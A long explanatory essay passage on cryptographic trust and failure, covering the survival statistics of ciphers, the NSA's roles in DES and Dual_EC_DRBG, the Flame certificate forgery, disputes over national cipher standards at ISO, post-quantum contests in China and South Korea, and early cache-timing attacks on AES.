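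The 22-year median depends heavily on SHA-1. By that age only seven schemes remained under observation, and SHA-1's break lowered the curve from 52% to 45%. Dating its failure to the theoretical attack of 2005 instead of the collision of 2017 would reduce the median to 17 years. Some other dates are also doubtful. Gupta and Rana date MD4's failure to 2004, eight years after Dobbertin published collisions. They give NTRUSign 13 years, although the attack they cite came after nine. The curve also stays flat after the last break, so it assigns no further risk to RSA and McEliece.

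The list also leaves out nearly all the schemes that failed quickly. In a thread about the hash function *BLAKE2*, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list was more open about doing the same. He had estimated practical lifetimes of about 22 years for block ciphers and 12 for hash functions, after three years of public testing. When someone objected that he had ignored the short-lived SHA-0, he said he was considering only "the best of the best", but nobody choosing a new scheme knows whether it belongs in that group.

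### Years, hours and new mathematics

Bernstein doubts that calendar time is what matters. He thinks a simpler explanation for attacks taking years is that the few available experts are spread too thin, rather than that each idea depends on the one before. If so, a year in which 20 specialists attack a scheme counts for much more than a year in which nobody looks at it. The AES finalists have 135 scheme-years between them, but most of the effort since 2000 has gone into Rijndael. If only Rijndael's 27 years count, the upper limit on the hazard rises from 2.2% to 11%.

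Old schemes can also go unbroken because nobody would gain much from breaking them. Aurora (2007) made a half-joking table of the stages in a hash function's life. In the last stage, everyone assumes the function is weak, but no expert can get a paper published by breaking it.

Expert hours would be a better unit than years, but hardly anyone records them. AI systems may also make years a less reliable guide to hours of work. HAWK had been public for about four years when an AI system found the 2026 attack in roughly 60 hours.

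Even a good record of the hours spent attacking schemes would not predict when a new technique will arrive. Differential and linear cryptanalysis, two general ways of tracing patterns through a cipher, became public in the early 1990s and broke many ciphers within a few years. Wang's team announced collisions for four hash functions in one short paper in 2004. The attack that broke SIKE used a theorem from a neighbouring field.

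Progress on lattices has been just as uneven. The best attacks on Kyber rely on sieving, which combines many lattice points to find shorter and shorter ones. Gupta and Rana calculate that better sieving methods reduced the work of attacking a Kyber-768-sized problem by 78 bits between 2008 and 2016, or almost ten bits a year. The main term in that work has not improved in the nine years since. Treating these improvements as random events, they estimate a 36% chance that the next five years will also bring none. The estimate depends on an assumed starting rate of four improvements in eight years, but it shows that five years without an improvement would be unsurprising even if more were still to come.

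New techniques also make the 3/N limit too optimistic. The formula treats each scheme as a separate test, but four of the six CAESAR winners use AES or its cipher round. If one discovery could break all four, their 20 scheme-years without a published break would be little better evidence of security than five.

### What five years of silence show

Five years without a published break are good evidence that a scheme resists the techniques that capable people have tried on it. In the example with 40 weak and 60 strong schemes, a newly published scheme has a 46% chance of being broken within five years. One that has already survived five years has about a 10% chance of being broken in the next five. Waiting another five years would leave that chance at about 10%, because almost all the weak schemes have already been broken. The lack of a published break also doesn't rule out a secret attack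 like the one used in Flame.

Expert warnings can add information beyond a scheme's age. According to Bernstein, public attacks usually begin when someone notices a dangerous structure in a scheme, often one that resembles something already broken. He suggests that competitions track the lines of attack that experts consider unexplored. MD5's users should have heeded such warnings. But warnings can also be wrong. After SHA-1's collision attack, many cryptographers expected its successor, SHA-2, to be broken too, but nobody has broken it in the 25 years since it was published. Bernstein admits that a chain of analogies can link any scheme to a broken one, and that rivals in a competition would have a strong incentive to construct one.

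## What intelligence agencies knew and did, from DES to Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA has advised on American cipher standards since the 1970s, and it also breaks ciphers. It has reasons to want a standard strong enough to protect American data and reasons to want one it can break. It seems to have acted on both at different times.

### The short key and strong S-boxes of DES

DES began as a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a bank's central computer. IBM developed it and submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which adopted it in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. In each round, half of the block goes through eight S-boxes, tables that replace six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only non-linear part of DES, so badly chosen ones would make it easy to break.

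According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes in DES. It also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Alan Konheim, a member of IBM's team, said that IBM sent the S-boxes to Washington and got different ones back, while Walter Tuchman, who led the team, said that IBM had designed the whole algorithm itself.

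Critics distrusted both the key length and the substitution tables, or S-boxes. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all 2^56 keys in about a day. The year before, they and several colleagues had found patterns in the S-boxes that looked deliberate. Because IBM had not published its design criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the patterns were a defence or a back door, a hidden weakness that lets insiders read the messages.

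An explanation emerged after *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, described a new attack in 1990. The attack tracks the difference between two messages rather than the messages themselves. Before each S-box, DES XORs part of the key, k, into the data. Two inputs a and b become a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k, and the XOR of those is a ⊕ b, so the unknown key cancels out. The attacker therefore knows the difference going into an S-box and can predict, with some probability, the difference coming out. If a chain of these predictions holds through most of the cipher, the encrypted messages reveal bits of the key. The first version of the attack was faster than trying every key for DES reduced to 15 or fewer rounds. Two years later Biham and Shamir extended it to the full 16 rounds.

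IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, published the design criteria. Each input difference to an S-box can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and IBM allowed no more than eight of them to give the same output difference. Each S-box in the attacker's chain of differences therefore reduces the chain's probability by at least a factor of four, and other criteria forced chains to go through many S-boxes. The best remaining chain gets through two cipher rounds with probability 35/8192, or about one in 234. The attack on full DES has to repeat it six times, which works about once in 234^6, or about 2^47, attempts. Biham and Shamir's attack therefore needs about 2^47 chosen messages, so the victim would have to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of data for the attacker.

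Coppersmith wrote that IBM kept the criteria secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The secrecy hurt designers elsewhere. For example, an attack that used some of the same ideas broke the four-round version of the Japanese cipher FEAL within a year.

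DES was less resistant to linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. This attack needs roughly a tenth as much data as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages. As far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM had used only a weak form of the design criterion that would have protected against it. The NSA either did not know the technique in the 1970s or did not pass it on.

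Anyone could calculate how vulnerable the short key made DES. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. A cipher that could only be attacked by trying every key would have suited an agency with the largest computers in the world, at least until others had enough computing power to do the same.

### The secret attack in Flame

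The developers of the espionage software Flame used their unpublished attack on MD5 to break into computers. One of Microsoft's licensing services was still signing certificates with MD5. The developers got it to sign a harmless-looking certificate with the same MD5 hash as a second certificate that could be used to sign software, then copied the signature onto the second one. This let Flame pose as a Windows update.

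Forging the certificate used by the Flame malware took a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with two different texts and adds data to each until their MD5 fingerprints match. Academics had published a method for this in 2007, but Marc Stevens reconstructed the collision from Flame's certificate and found that it used a different one. The Washington Post reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. The public attacks were already a good reason to stop using MD5, so Microsoft could have protected its users without knowing about the secret method.

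### How Dual_EC_DRBG can betray its user

A pseudorandom number generator stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. Software keeps some of these numbers secret, as keys, and sends others openly, for example at the start of a secure web connection. Anyone who can predict the secret numbers from the public ones can read the traffic.

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short) uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Its internal state is a secret number s. Write sP for s copies of P added together, and x( ) for the first coordinate of a point. Each step computes

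output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can reconstruct the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get d·sQ = s·dQ = sP. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so they can compute everything it produces from then on.

The same trick works with whole numbers on a clock with 101 hours. Let Q = 7 and d = 5, so P = 35. If the state is 20, the output is 20 × 7 = 140, which is 39 on the clock, and the next state is 20 × 35 = 700, which is 94. Someone who sees 39 and knows d can compute 5 × 39 = 195, which is also 94. Anyone could work out d from P and Q on a clock, but doing so on the curve that Dual EC uses would take about 2^128 operations.

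The attack needs little more than one 30-byte block of output. The attacker tries all 2^16 values of the missing bits. About half don't correspond to any point on the curve, which leaves about 2^15 candidates, and a few more bytes of output identify the right one. With only 28 bytes, the attacker has about 2^31 candidates, which is still a practical number to search. Below about 26 bytes, the search becomes infeasible.

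A suitable d exists for any choice of P and Q, so the risk is that somebody knows it. A designer who picks d first and then calculates the points will know it, but one who generates Q by hashing a public phrase can prove that they don't. The NSA supplied P and Q, and the standard contained no explanation of where they came from.

### From draft to withdrawal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | Dual EC appears in a draft US banking standard |
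| January 2005 | The company Certicom files a patent application that describes the back door |
| June 2006 | NIST publishes its standard, with Dual EC as one of four generators |
| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft present the back door publicly |
| November 2007 | NIST declines to withdraw Dual EC |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on leaked NSA documents, and NIST advises against using Dual EC |
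| April 2014 | NIST removes Dual EC from its recommendations |

People inside the process had doubts early on. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an exchange from October 2004. John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from, and Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop, replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q verifiably and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. Kelsey was one of the standard's two named authors, but he wrote in a draft that the mathematics was at "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from the NSA, among others.

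By Kelsey's account, Ferguson had reported the problem to the banking-standards committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and had no objection to users choosing their own. NIST added instructions for choosing other points, but recommended against it and would certify only products that used the NSA's.

Researchers also told NIST in 2006 that the output was measurably biased, and that releasing fewer bits per step would have prevented their attacks. That change would also have closed the back door, but NIST published the standard unchanged. In 2003, the United States had objected to an entire draft ISO standard on random numbers and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO adopted the replacement two years later. The NSA called the international effort "a challenge in finesse" in internal memos, according to the 2013 news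 reports.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. But RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE software library, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid $10 million for this. Nobody outside the agency has seen d, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial, but the memos, the payment and the refusal to let Johnson discuss a verifiable Q make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

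### Testing the back door in real products

Real products do not always reveal a convenient 30 bytes. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested four libraries that implement TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In each library, they replaced P and Q with points for which they knew d, then tried to decrypt a connection. The times are worst cases on a 16-processor cluster.

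| Library | Useful bytes visible | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31–60 | 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 28–30 | 1–3 hours |
| OpenSSL, with a bug repaired | 32 | 1 second to 83 minutes or more |

OpenSSL's certified version failed whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so probably nobody had used it. Once repaired, it was sometimes harder to attack because the attacker had to guess the time, counter and process number that it mixed into the generator's state.

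In the 2006 version of Dual EC, such extra input would often have defeated the back door. In March 2007 NIST added another state update at the end of each request, which let an attacker calculate the state just before the extra input arrived. The official purpose was to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this without helping the attacker. None of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues ran depended on the revision, although the one on OpenSSL nearly did.

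An NSA employee also co-wrote a 2008 proposal to let TLS connections reveal more random bytes. Bernstein and his co-authors could find no good reason for it. The change would have reduced the computation needed to attack BSAFE for Java by a factor of about 65,000. Both BSAFE libraries had some support for the change, but that support was inactive in the versions tested.

The case of the equipment maker Juniper Networks shows what can happen when someone else takes over a back door. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the software for its NetScreen devices, which companies use to encrypt traffic between offices. It used its own Q and meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that the second generator never ran, because two parts of the program shared a loop counter.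 The same release lengthened the random values that the devices sent unencrypted from 20 bytes, which was too few for the attack, to 32.

In 2012 an intruder replaced the Q in Juniper's Dual EC generator. Juniper did not notice until 2015, and at first it restored its old Q instead of removing Dual EC. To test the attack, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q and decrypted the device's connections from recorded traffic. Juniper had tested the generator by the approved procedure, and the laboratory that certified the product had missed the error. No statistical test could have revealed the switch, because the output looked random.

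### Why the warning did not stop Dual EC

Shumow and Ferguson publicly warned of the problem about a year after NIST published the standard, and the banking-standards committee had heard of it even before publication. Most cryptographers then assumed that nobody would use Dual EC, since it was slow, biased and suspect, but the companies shipping it had other incentives. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that much of RSA's market was the US government and its suppliers, and that having Dual EC as the default helped the company meet certification requirements. By 2013, NIST's list of validated products included dozens of libraries that implemented it.

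NIST wrote to Schneier in 2007 that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would. That put the burden of proof on the critics, who could not meet it without access to the NSA's files. NIST could have asked the agency to prove that it did not know d, or generated a new Q itself. Dual EC also never competed in a public contest, where rivals would have had a reason to attack it and NIST would have had to explain why it won. NIST's draft standard was open for comment for only six and a half weeks.

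### Hidden flaws and hidden attacks

Dual EC had a flaw built into its design, which outsiders could find by reading the specification. Standards bodies can reduce this risk by requiring designers to explain every constant. Kyber's designers avoided a universal constant like Dual EC's Q, which an agency could choose, by giving each key its own public matrix generated from a random seed.

Explanations help much less against a hidden attack, like the one in Flame, because the designers may be honest and know nothing about it. Outsiders can only find the attack by discovering it themselves, which took 16 years in the case of DES.

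An agency could also combine a secret attack with influence over a standard. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) considers an attacker who secretly knows how to break some elliptic curves and wants one of them to become a standard. If one curve in a million is weak, the attacker can generate about a million candidates to find a weak one and submit it. The difficulty depends on how strictly the public limits the ways of choosing a curve. Even a curve generated from a published seed may be suspect, because its author could have tried many seeds.

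### NIST's review and new rules

After the 2013 disclosures, NIST asked an outside advisory committee to review its cryptographic work. The reviewers found that NIST had lacked expertise in some areas and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). In slides about the review, NIST (2014) conceded that it had many reasons to reject or modify Dual EC.

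The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more closely with industry and academia. It said NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but must be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted", according to Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*. US law still requires NIST to consult the agency. Rules NIST adopted in 2016 commit it to openness, public comment on drafts and regular reviews of existing standards. They did not restore everyone's trust, and suspicion of the NSA later contributed to ISO's rejection of the agency's ciphers Simon and Speck.

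### MATZOV and the argument over Kyber-512

In April 2022 MATZOV, the Israeli military unit behind the lattice results, published an improved "dual" attack. It uses short points of a related lattice to test guesses for part of the secret. MATZOV calculated that the attack brought Kyber, Saber and Dilithium below NIST's security thresholds. In his IEEE Security & Privacy column, Schneier calls them "weakened" in one sentence and "broken" in the next. "Weakened" is more accurate, because the attack still requires far too much computation to run. Schneier adds that the researchers had trouble publishing because they wanted to stay anonymous.

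In 2023 Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed that the analysis behind the lower estimates relied on an assumption about the test's statistics that fails in the cases that matter. Others have since recovered part of the improvement without that assumption. If MATZOV had kept its work secret, it might not have discovered the mistake so soon.

Bernstein suspects that NIST is still too close to the NSA. In 2022 he requested NIST's records of its dealings with the agency over the post-quantum competition, and sued when they did not arrive. NIST says that the NSA gave feedback but NIST made the decisions. By late 2023 Bernstein had not produced evidence that the NSA had altered Kyber. The records could show whether the agency influenced the choice, but they would probably not show whether it has a better attack on lattices than the publicly known ones, because the NSA didn't have to tell NIST about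 one.

Bernstein's technical complaint is about Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber. The designers' central estimate was eight bits above NIST's minimum, but he says that one simple later improvement removes almost ten bits from such estimates. NIST counters that gate counts leave out the work of accessing memory, and that a real attack would need an enormous amount of memory. Bernstein replied that NIST had multiplied the work of computation by the work of memory access when it should have added them. For a step that takes a thousand operations of computation and memory access equivalent to a million more, adding gives 1,001,000 operations, while multiplying gives a billion. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum project, told New Scientist in 2023 that experts could reasonably disagree and that NIST still considered Kyber-512 at least as hard to break as AES-128.

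Bernstein is right that the amounts of work should be added, but that does not settle how much work memory access adds in a real attack. The dispute also does not suggest a back door like the one in Dual EC. An attack requiring 2^135 gates, the designers' lowest estimate, would take the imaginary data centre about 10^18 years, even if it could process one gate per operation.

But the estimates may keep falling. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), also by Bernstein, recalls a 2010 proposal for 256-dimensional lattices that supposedly took 2^150 operations to break. Later attacks have drastically reduced that figure. Papers from October and December 2025 claim to reduce the security of lattice schemes in general by a few more bits, and one from February 2026 claims a similar reduction by exploiting Kyber's structure. Bernstein wants users to keep an older algorithm running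 alongside Kyber, a precaution the NSA does not require for its own systems.

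## National cipher standards and distrust between states

After Dual_EC_DRBG, governments had clear reason to distrust a cipher from another country's intelligence agency. The obvious alternative is to design one at home. Nguyễn Quốc Toàn, who directs Vietnam's state cryptography institute, argued in VietNamNet's *Việt Nam công bố 3 dự thảo tiêu chuẩn mật mã* (2026) that any dependence on others exposes a country to outside control and the theft of its secrets.

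Few countries have enough cryptographers to attack everything they might design, so Vietnam has compromised between adopting foreign designs and creating its own. In October 2026 it published three draft standards. Two are ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's standardised versions of Kyber and Dilithium. The third is a national signature scheme that borrows from SPHINCS+ but uses parameters controlled in Vietnam, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam avance ses pions dans la cryptographie post-quantique* (2026).

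States that want other countries to accept a cipher designed at home often submit it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards bodies vote on proposals and try to reach consensus. ISO does not hold a competition, so delegates judge a design largely on what its designers tell them and on whatever attacks outsiders have tried.

### The structure in Russia's S-box

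Russia standardised the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the block cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. The designers worked in secret. Both algorithms use the same S-box, a table of 256 bytes called π, and the standards include no explanation of where it came from. When cryptographers asked about it at conferences, the designers usually answered that they had picked it at random from some set and had lost the program that generated it.

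Several countries raised the question again in 2018, when ISO was considering adding Kuznyechik to its block-cipher standard. Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), the project's editors, replied in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* that the designers had found the table in 2007 by a pseudo-random search and that "no secret structure was enforced". The search favoured tables that resist differential and linear cryptanalysis and, as a precaution against attacks like XSL, satisfy as few simple equations as possible.

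Léo Perrin and two colleagues had already found two complicated ways to compute the table from smaller parts. In 2019 Perrin, in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, described a much simpler one, which he named TKlog. A special kind of multiplication arranges the 255 non-zero bytes in 17 rows and 15 columns. In 16 of the rows, the S-box follows the formula

π(x) = f(row of x) ⊕ g(column of x)

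where ⊕ is XOR. The bytes 2 and 45, for example, are neighbours in one row. The S-box turns them into 221 and 1, and the XOR of those is 220. Directly below them are 4 and 90, which become 207 and 19, and their XOR is also 220. The same two columns differ by 220 in all 16 rows. Just 31 numbers, 16 for the rows and 15 for the columns, therefore determine 240 of the table's 256 entries.

There are about 2^1684 ways to arrange the 256 byte values in a table, and only about 2^82.6 of them are TKlogs. A random table is therefore a TKlog with probability 2^−1601. Perrin (2020), in *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row. Even if the designers had tried 2^80 random tables, the chance of finding a TKlog would have been only 2^−1521.

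Shishkin and Marshalko had argued, about the earlier discoveries, that any table has many representations. That is true, but almost no table has a short one. Suppose it takes 900 bits to describe the TKlog family, plus 83 to pick out π. There are fewer than 2^984 descriptions of that length or shorter, so the chance that a random table has one is at most about 2^−700. Perrin therefore cannot have found the pattern merely by looking at enough families.

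The designers insisted that the structure was a coincidence. At an ISO meeting in Paris in October 2019, the S-box's alleged designer told Perrin again that it was random and that he had lost the program.

None of this proves that there is a back door. Arnaud Bannier had shown that one type of back door requires an S-box that maps certain evenly shifted groups of inputs to similar groups of outputs. Russia's table has such groups in its output, but its input groups come from multiplication. Perrin noticed that Streebog's mixing step interacts oddly with both kinds, but he found no attack, and none that uses the structure is publicly known. An honest designer might want structure because it makes hardware cheaper, although implementers can only use it if the designer discloses it. The case that the designers concealed how they made the table is about as strong as such a case can be, and much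 stronger than the case that they concealed a weakness. Perrin advises against using or standardising either algorithm until the designers explain the whole design.

### Why ISO rejected Simon and Speck

In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for very small devices, and soon proposed them for ISO's lightweight cryptography standard. Two of the designers became the project's editors, responsible for answering objections to their own work. In the first consultation, Russia supported the United States, while Germany and Norway objected.

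The designers had not explained how they chose the number of cipher rounds, and one of them told ISO's experts that explaining it was not the designers' job. In 2017 the designers released a document that mostly cited attacks by outsiders. It put the safety margin at about 30% on average and above 25% for every version.

Some of the experts tried to reproduce those figures. Simon with 128-bit blocks and keys has 68 rounds. The NSA team wrote that the best single pattern an attacker could use worked for 37 rounds, and that combining many patterns might extend this by 50% in the worst case, to about 55. Adding one round at each end would bring an attack to 57 or 58 rounds, leaving a margin of about 15%. After the experts complained, the team replaced 50% with 25%, which raises the margin to about 29%. For Speck, the experts never got a margin above about 18%.

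NIST had accepted a 30% margin for Rijndael, so a margin like this need not have ruled out Simon. But Rijndael's margin was based on published attacks, while the argument over Simon depended on internal analysis that the NSA's staff would not show. They also refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 about every attack that academics later published, or whether it knew of others. Answers would have been weak evidence, since nobody could have detected a false "no". An NSA delegate who had worked on standardising Dual_EC_DRBG asked the experts to put it aside, but the refusal made that harder.

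The editors gradually dropped every version with blocks shorter than 128 bits, though small blocks had been much of the ciphers' appeal. The editors still did not win a stable majority.

| Meeting that considered the ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

ISO's rules allow a two-thirds vote to count as consensus if there is doubt, but the working group still faced sustained opposition after the second ballot. At the April 2018 meeting in Wuhan, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four wanted another draft and four abstained. The group's stated reasons were that the designs were poorly motivated and their security was not well enough understood. It added that this was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality. Neal Ziring of the NSA defended them as good ciphers that had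 been analysed for years inside and outside the agency. At the time, no published attack reached all the rounds of either cipher.

One delegate who opposed the ciphers said that the Russians and Chinese were much more cooperative in addressing concerns. After Perrin's discovery the following year, that assessment looks generous to Russia. Not all of ISO shared the working group's distrust. In November 2018, ISO published standards that use Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different committee was responsible for them, and ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in 2024.

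### China's ciphers and its new call

China had more success at ISO. The dates below are from the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026).

| Algorithm | Kind | Chinese industry standard | ISO standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Elliptic-curve signatures | 2012 | 2018 |
| SM3 | Hash function | 2012 | 2018 |
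| ZUC | Stream cipher | 2012 | 2020 |
| SM4 | Block cipher | 2012 | 2021 |

All four algorithms were Chinese standards before ISO adopted them. ISO added SM2 signatures and SM3 in new editions of existing standards, and ZUC and SM4 through amendments. None had won an open competition, but outsiders had some chance to attack them. Before the phone industry adopted ZUC as an option for encrypting 4G traffic, researchers found that two different starting values could produce the same stream of key bits, and its designers changed the start-up procedure. SM3 came from a team led by Xiaoyun Wang, whose attacks had ended confidence in MD5 and SHA-1.

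China's first post-quantum contest, in 2018 and 2019, accepted only Chinese designers. It drew 36 entries, and its documents were only in Chinese, according to QApp's *CACR post-quantum competition*. In February 2025 the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards announced a worldwide contest for public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. Experts quoted in The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* suggested that China feared American back doors and wanted to rely on itself.

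Contributors to NIST's mailing list discussed the plan within days, in a thread that began with Guilin Wang's *China has just released "Announcement on Launching the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)"* (2025). John Mattsson, a regular contributor, asked whether China would publish comments and evaluation reports as NIST does. He also objected to the draft's requirement that hash functions have twice as many bits of security against preimage attacks as against collisions. The Keccak capacity dispute was over the same rule, and Mattsson said people now saw it as a mistake.

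By March 2026 the institute had promised a public mailing list and a status report after each competition round. In the Chinese text of its slides, it also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, but the English text beside it omits this condition. Foreign cryptographers will probably consider the condition important, given the reaction to NIST's changes to Keccak.

The institute accepted public-key algorithms and hash functions until 30 June 2026 and published 119 proposals in September. Over the next two months, researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU) in China recorded 556 security flaws, many with the help of AI systems, according to a Reuters story in Boursorama's *Les modèles d'IA chinois contribuent à détecter les failles de chiffrement* (2026). That total includes both mathematical weaknesses and software errors, so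 it is not a count of broken proposals. China has not yet chosen any winners. Global Times' *China's homegrown Origin Wukong' superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities* (2026) cites a March forecast by Reuters that national post-quantum standards would probably follow within three years.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea has already finished a contest of this kind. A research group under its National Intelligence Service ran it, but outsiders could read and attack the designs. The first round began in November 2022 with seven KEMs and nine signature schemes. Four of each reached the second round, and in January 2025 the organisers chose the KEMs SMAUG-T and NTRU+ and the signature schemes HAETAE and AIMer.

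*Report on evaluation of KpqC Round-2 candidates* (Bernstein, Cottaar and colleagues, 2024) examined the security, proofs and speed of all eight remaining schemes. Jonghyun Kim of the NTRU+ team replied on the public mailing list KpqC-bulletin on 15 January 2025 that the report contained flaws. The organisers announced the winners the next day, which left little time to settle the argument in public. They published final specifications a year later, and the NTRU+ team updated theirs again in July 2026.

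The Military Counterintelligence Command co-developed SMAUG-T, one of the winners, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Unbreakable National Encryption with Quantum Technology'... Government Launches Pilot Project*. This might cause suspicion abroad that an open contest can't remove. But the contest does give foreign cryptographers a complete design to attack and named designers to question, whereas Russia's process gave them only the design.

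### Making a design easier to trust

Designers can derive each constant from a public rule that anyone can repeat. Rijndael's S-box is based on inverses in a finite number system. Its designers could justify this choice because no known table of that size resists differential and linear cryptanalysis better. Critics worried that the same simple rule might make Rijndael vulnerable to algebraic attacks.

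When no value for a constant is best, designers often use the digits of a familiar number or the hash of a short phrase. They still have to choose the number, the hash function and the way to convert the result. Twenty yes-or-no choices give about a million possible rules, each of which might look natural by itself. A dishonest designer can search these rules for one that produces a weak constant, just as they can search seeds for a weak elliptic curve.

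A published design rationale saves attackers from repeating failed work and gives them claims to test. A designer of BelT, the Belarusian standard, explained on a public mailing list why his team built its S-box from exponentiation, the inverse of the logarithm inside Russia's S-box. Perrin saw nothing wrong with that choice. But outsiders cannot check any reasons that a rationale leaves out. Shishkin and Marshalko listed properties that anyone can verify, but both an S-box found by random search and one deliberately built as a TKlog could have them.

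Rival states could also generate the constants together:

1. Each state picks a long random number and publishes its hash, which commits it to the number without revealing it.
2. Once all the hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They XOR the numbers and feed the result into an agreed formula that produces the constants.

If even one state picks its number at random and keeps it secret until step 2, the others can't steer the result. Suppose one constant in a million is weak. A state that searches for it will almost certainly get it, but a joint draw has only a one in a million chance of producing it. However, the last state to reveal its number learns the result first, and if it dislikes the result, it can claim a technical fault and force a new draw. The method also needs a hash function that every side already trusts, and it protects only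 the constants. It would not have protected SIKE, because Robert's attack works from any starting curve.

### What two rivals would need

Two rival states would therefore have to attack the algorithm themselves before accepting it. Both would need the complete design, several years and capable cryptanalysts, which the United States and China have. In March 2026 a team at XJTLU reported solving a challenge instance with half the dimension of Kyber-512 and concluded that the full standard has an ample safety margin (*XJTLU's PQC-X lab cracks Kyber challenge*, XJTLU, 2026). China benefits from having its own researchers test an American standard in public, but, as with SIKE's solved challenges, such a result measures only the method used.

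A rival's silence is harder to interpret. Suppose one state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has found a break. If the rival would publish half of the breaks it finds, its silence lowers that estimate to about 5%. If it would publish none, the estimate stays at 10%, however many years pass. A state that finds a break has a good reason to keep quiet, because it can read its rival's messages while moving its own secrets to another algorithm. It does risk that the rival has found the same break and is doing the same.

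Each side could take reassurance from seeing the other use the algorithm for its own secrets, but a government could secretly add a second layer of encryption. Researchers in other countries are probably the best check on both sides, since most academics gain more from publishing a break than from keeping it secret. They can still be far behind governments, as they were with DES.

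## Flaws in implementations that competitions did not test

Two rival states that trust the same algorithm still have to run it in software or on a chip. An implementation can leak the key or accept a forgery even when the algorithm is sound. Competition entrants supply code, but reviewers use it mostly to measure speed, and the final products often contain different code.

### How AES tables leak the key

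The fastest early AES programs for ordinary processors combined the S-box with most of the rest of a cipher round in four tables of 256 entries each. In the first round, such a program XORs each message byte p with a key byte k and looks up table entry p ⊕ k.

The time this takes depends on where the entry is. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Reading from the cache takes about 0.3 nanoseconds, while reading from main memory can take 50 to 150. Data enters the cache in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, which hold 16 table entries. An attacker who knows p and can tell which block the program read learns the first four bits of p ⊕ k, and therefore of k. Suppose p is 00111010 in binary and the program read the block with entries 144 to 159, whose numbers all start with 1001 in binary. Then k starts with 0011 ⊕ 1001 = 1010. Repeating this for all 16 key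 bytes gives half of a 128-bit key, and lookups in the second round give the rest.

Cryptographers call this kind of leak from a running implementation a side channel. NIST had considered timing leaks during the AES contest, but *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* listed table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". Kelsey, Schneier and two colleagues had suggested in 1998 that caches might reveal the keys of ciphers with large S-boxes, but had not demonstrated an attack.

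In *Cache-timing attacks on AES*, Bernstein (2004) timed an AES program on a 900 MHz processor and recorded which value of each message byte made encryption slowest. For three of the 16 bytes, XORing the slowest value with 135 nearly always gave the key byte, so a few minutes of timing revealed 24 bits of the key. Bernstein's *AES timing variability at a glance* then showed that encryption time varied with the data on all five processors tested, which came from AMD, Intel, IBM and Sun.

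By April 2005 Bernstein had recovered a complete AES key from a server. He got 105 bits from the timings and searched the remaining 2^23 possibilities (Bernstein 2005, in the mailing-list thread *AES cache timing attack*). Gutmann (2005) objected in the same thread that Bernstein had written the server specially to answer the attacker, whereas a real server would close the connection after the first bad packet.

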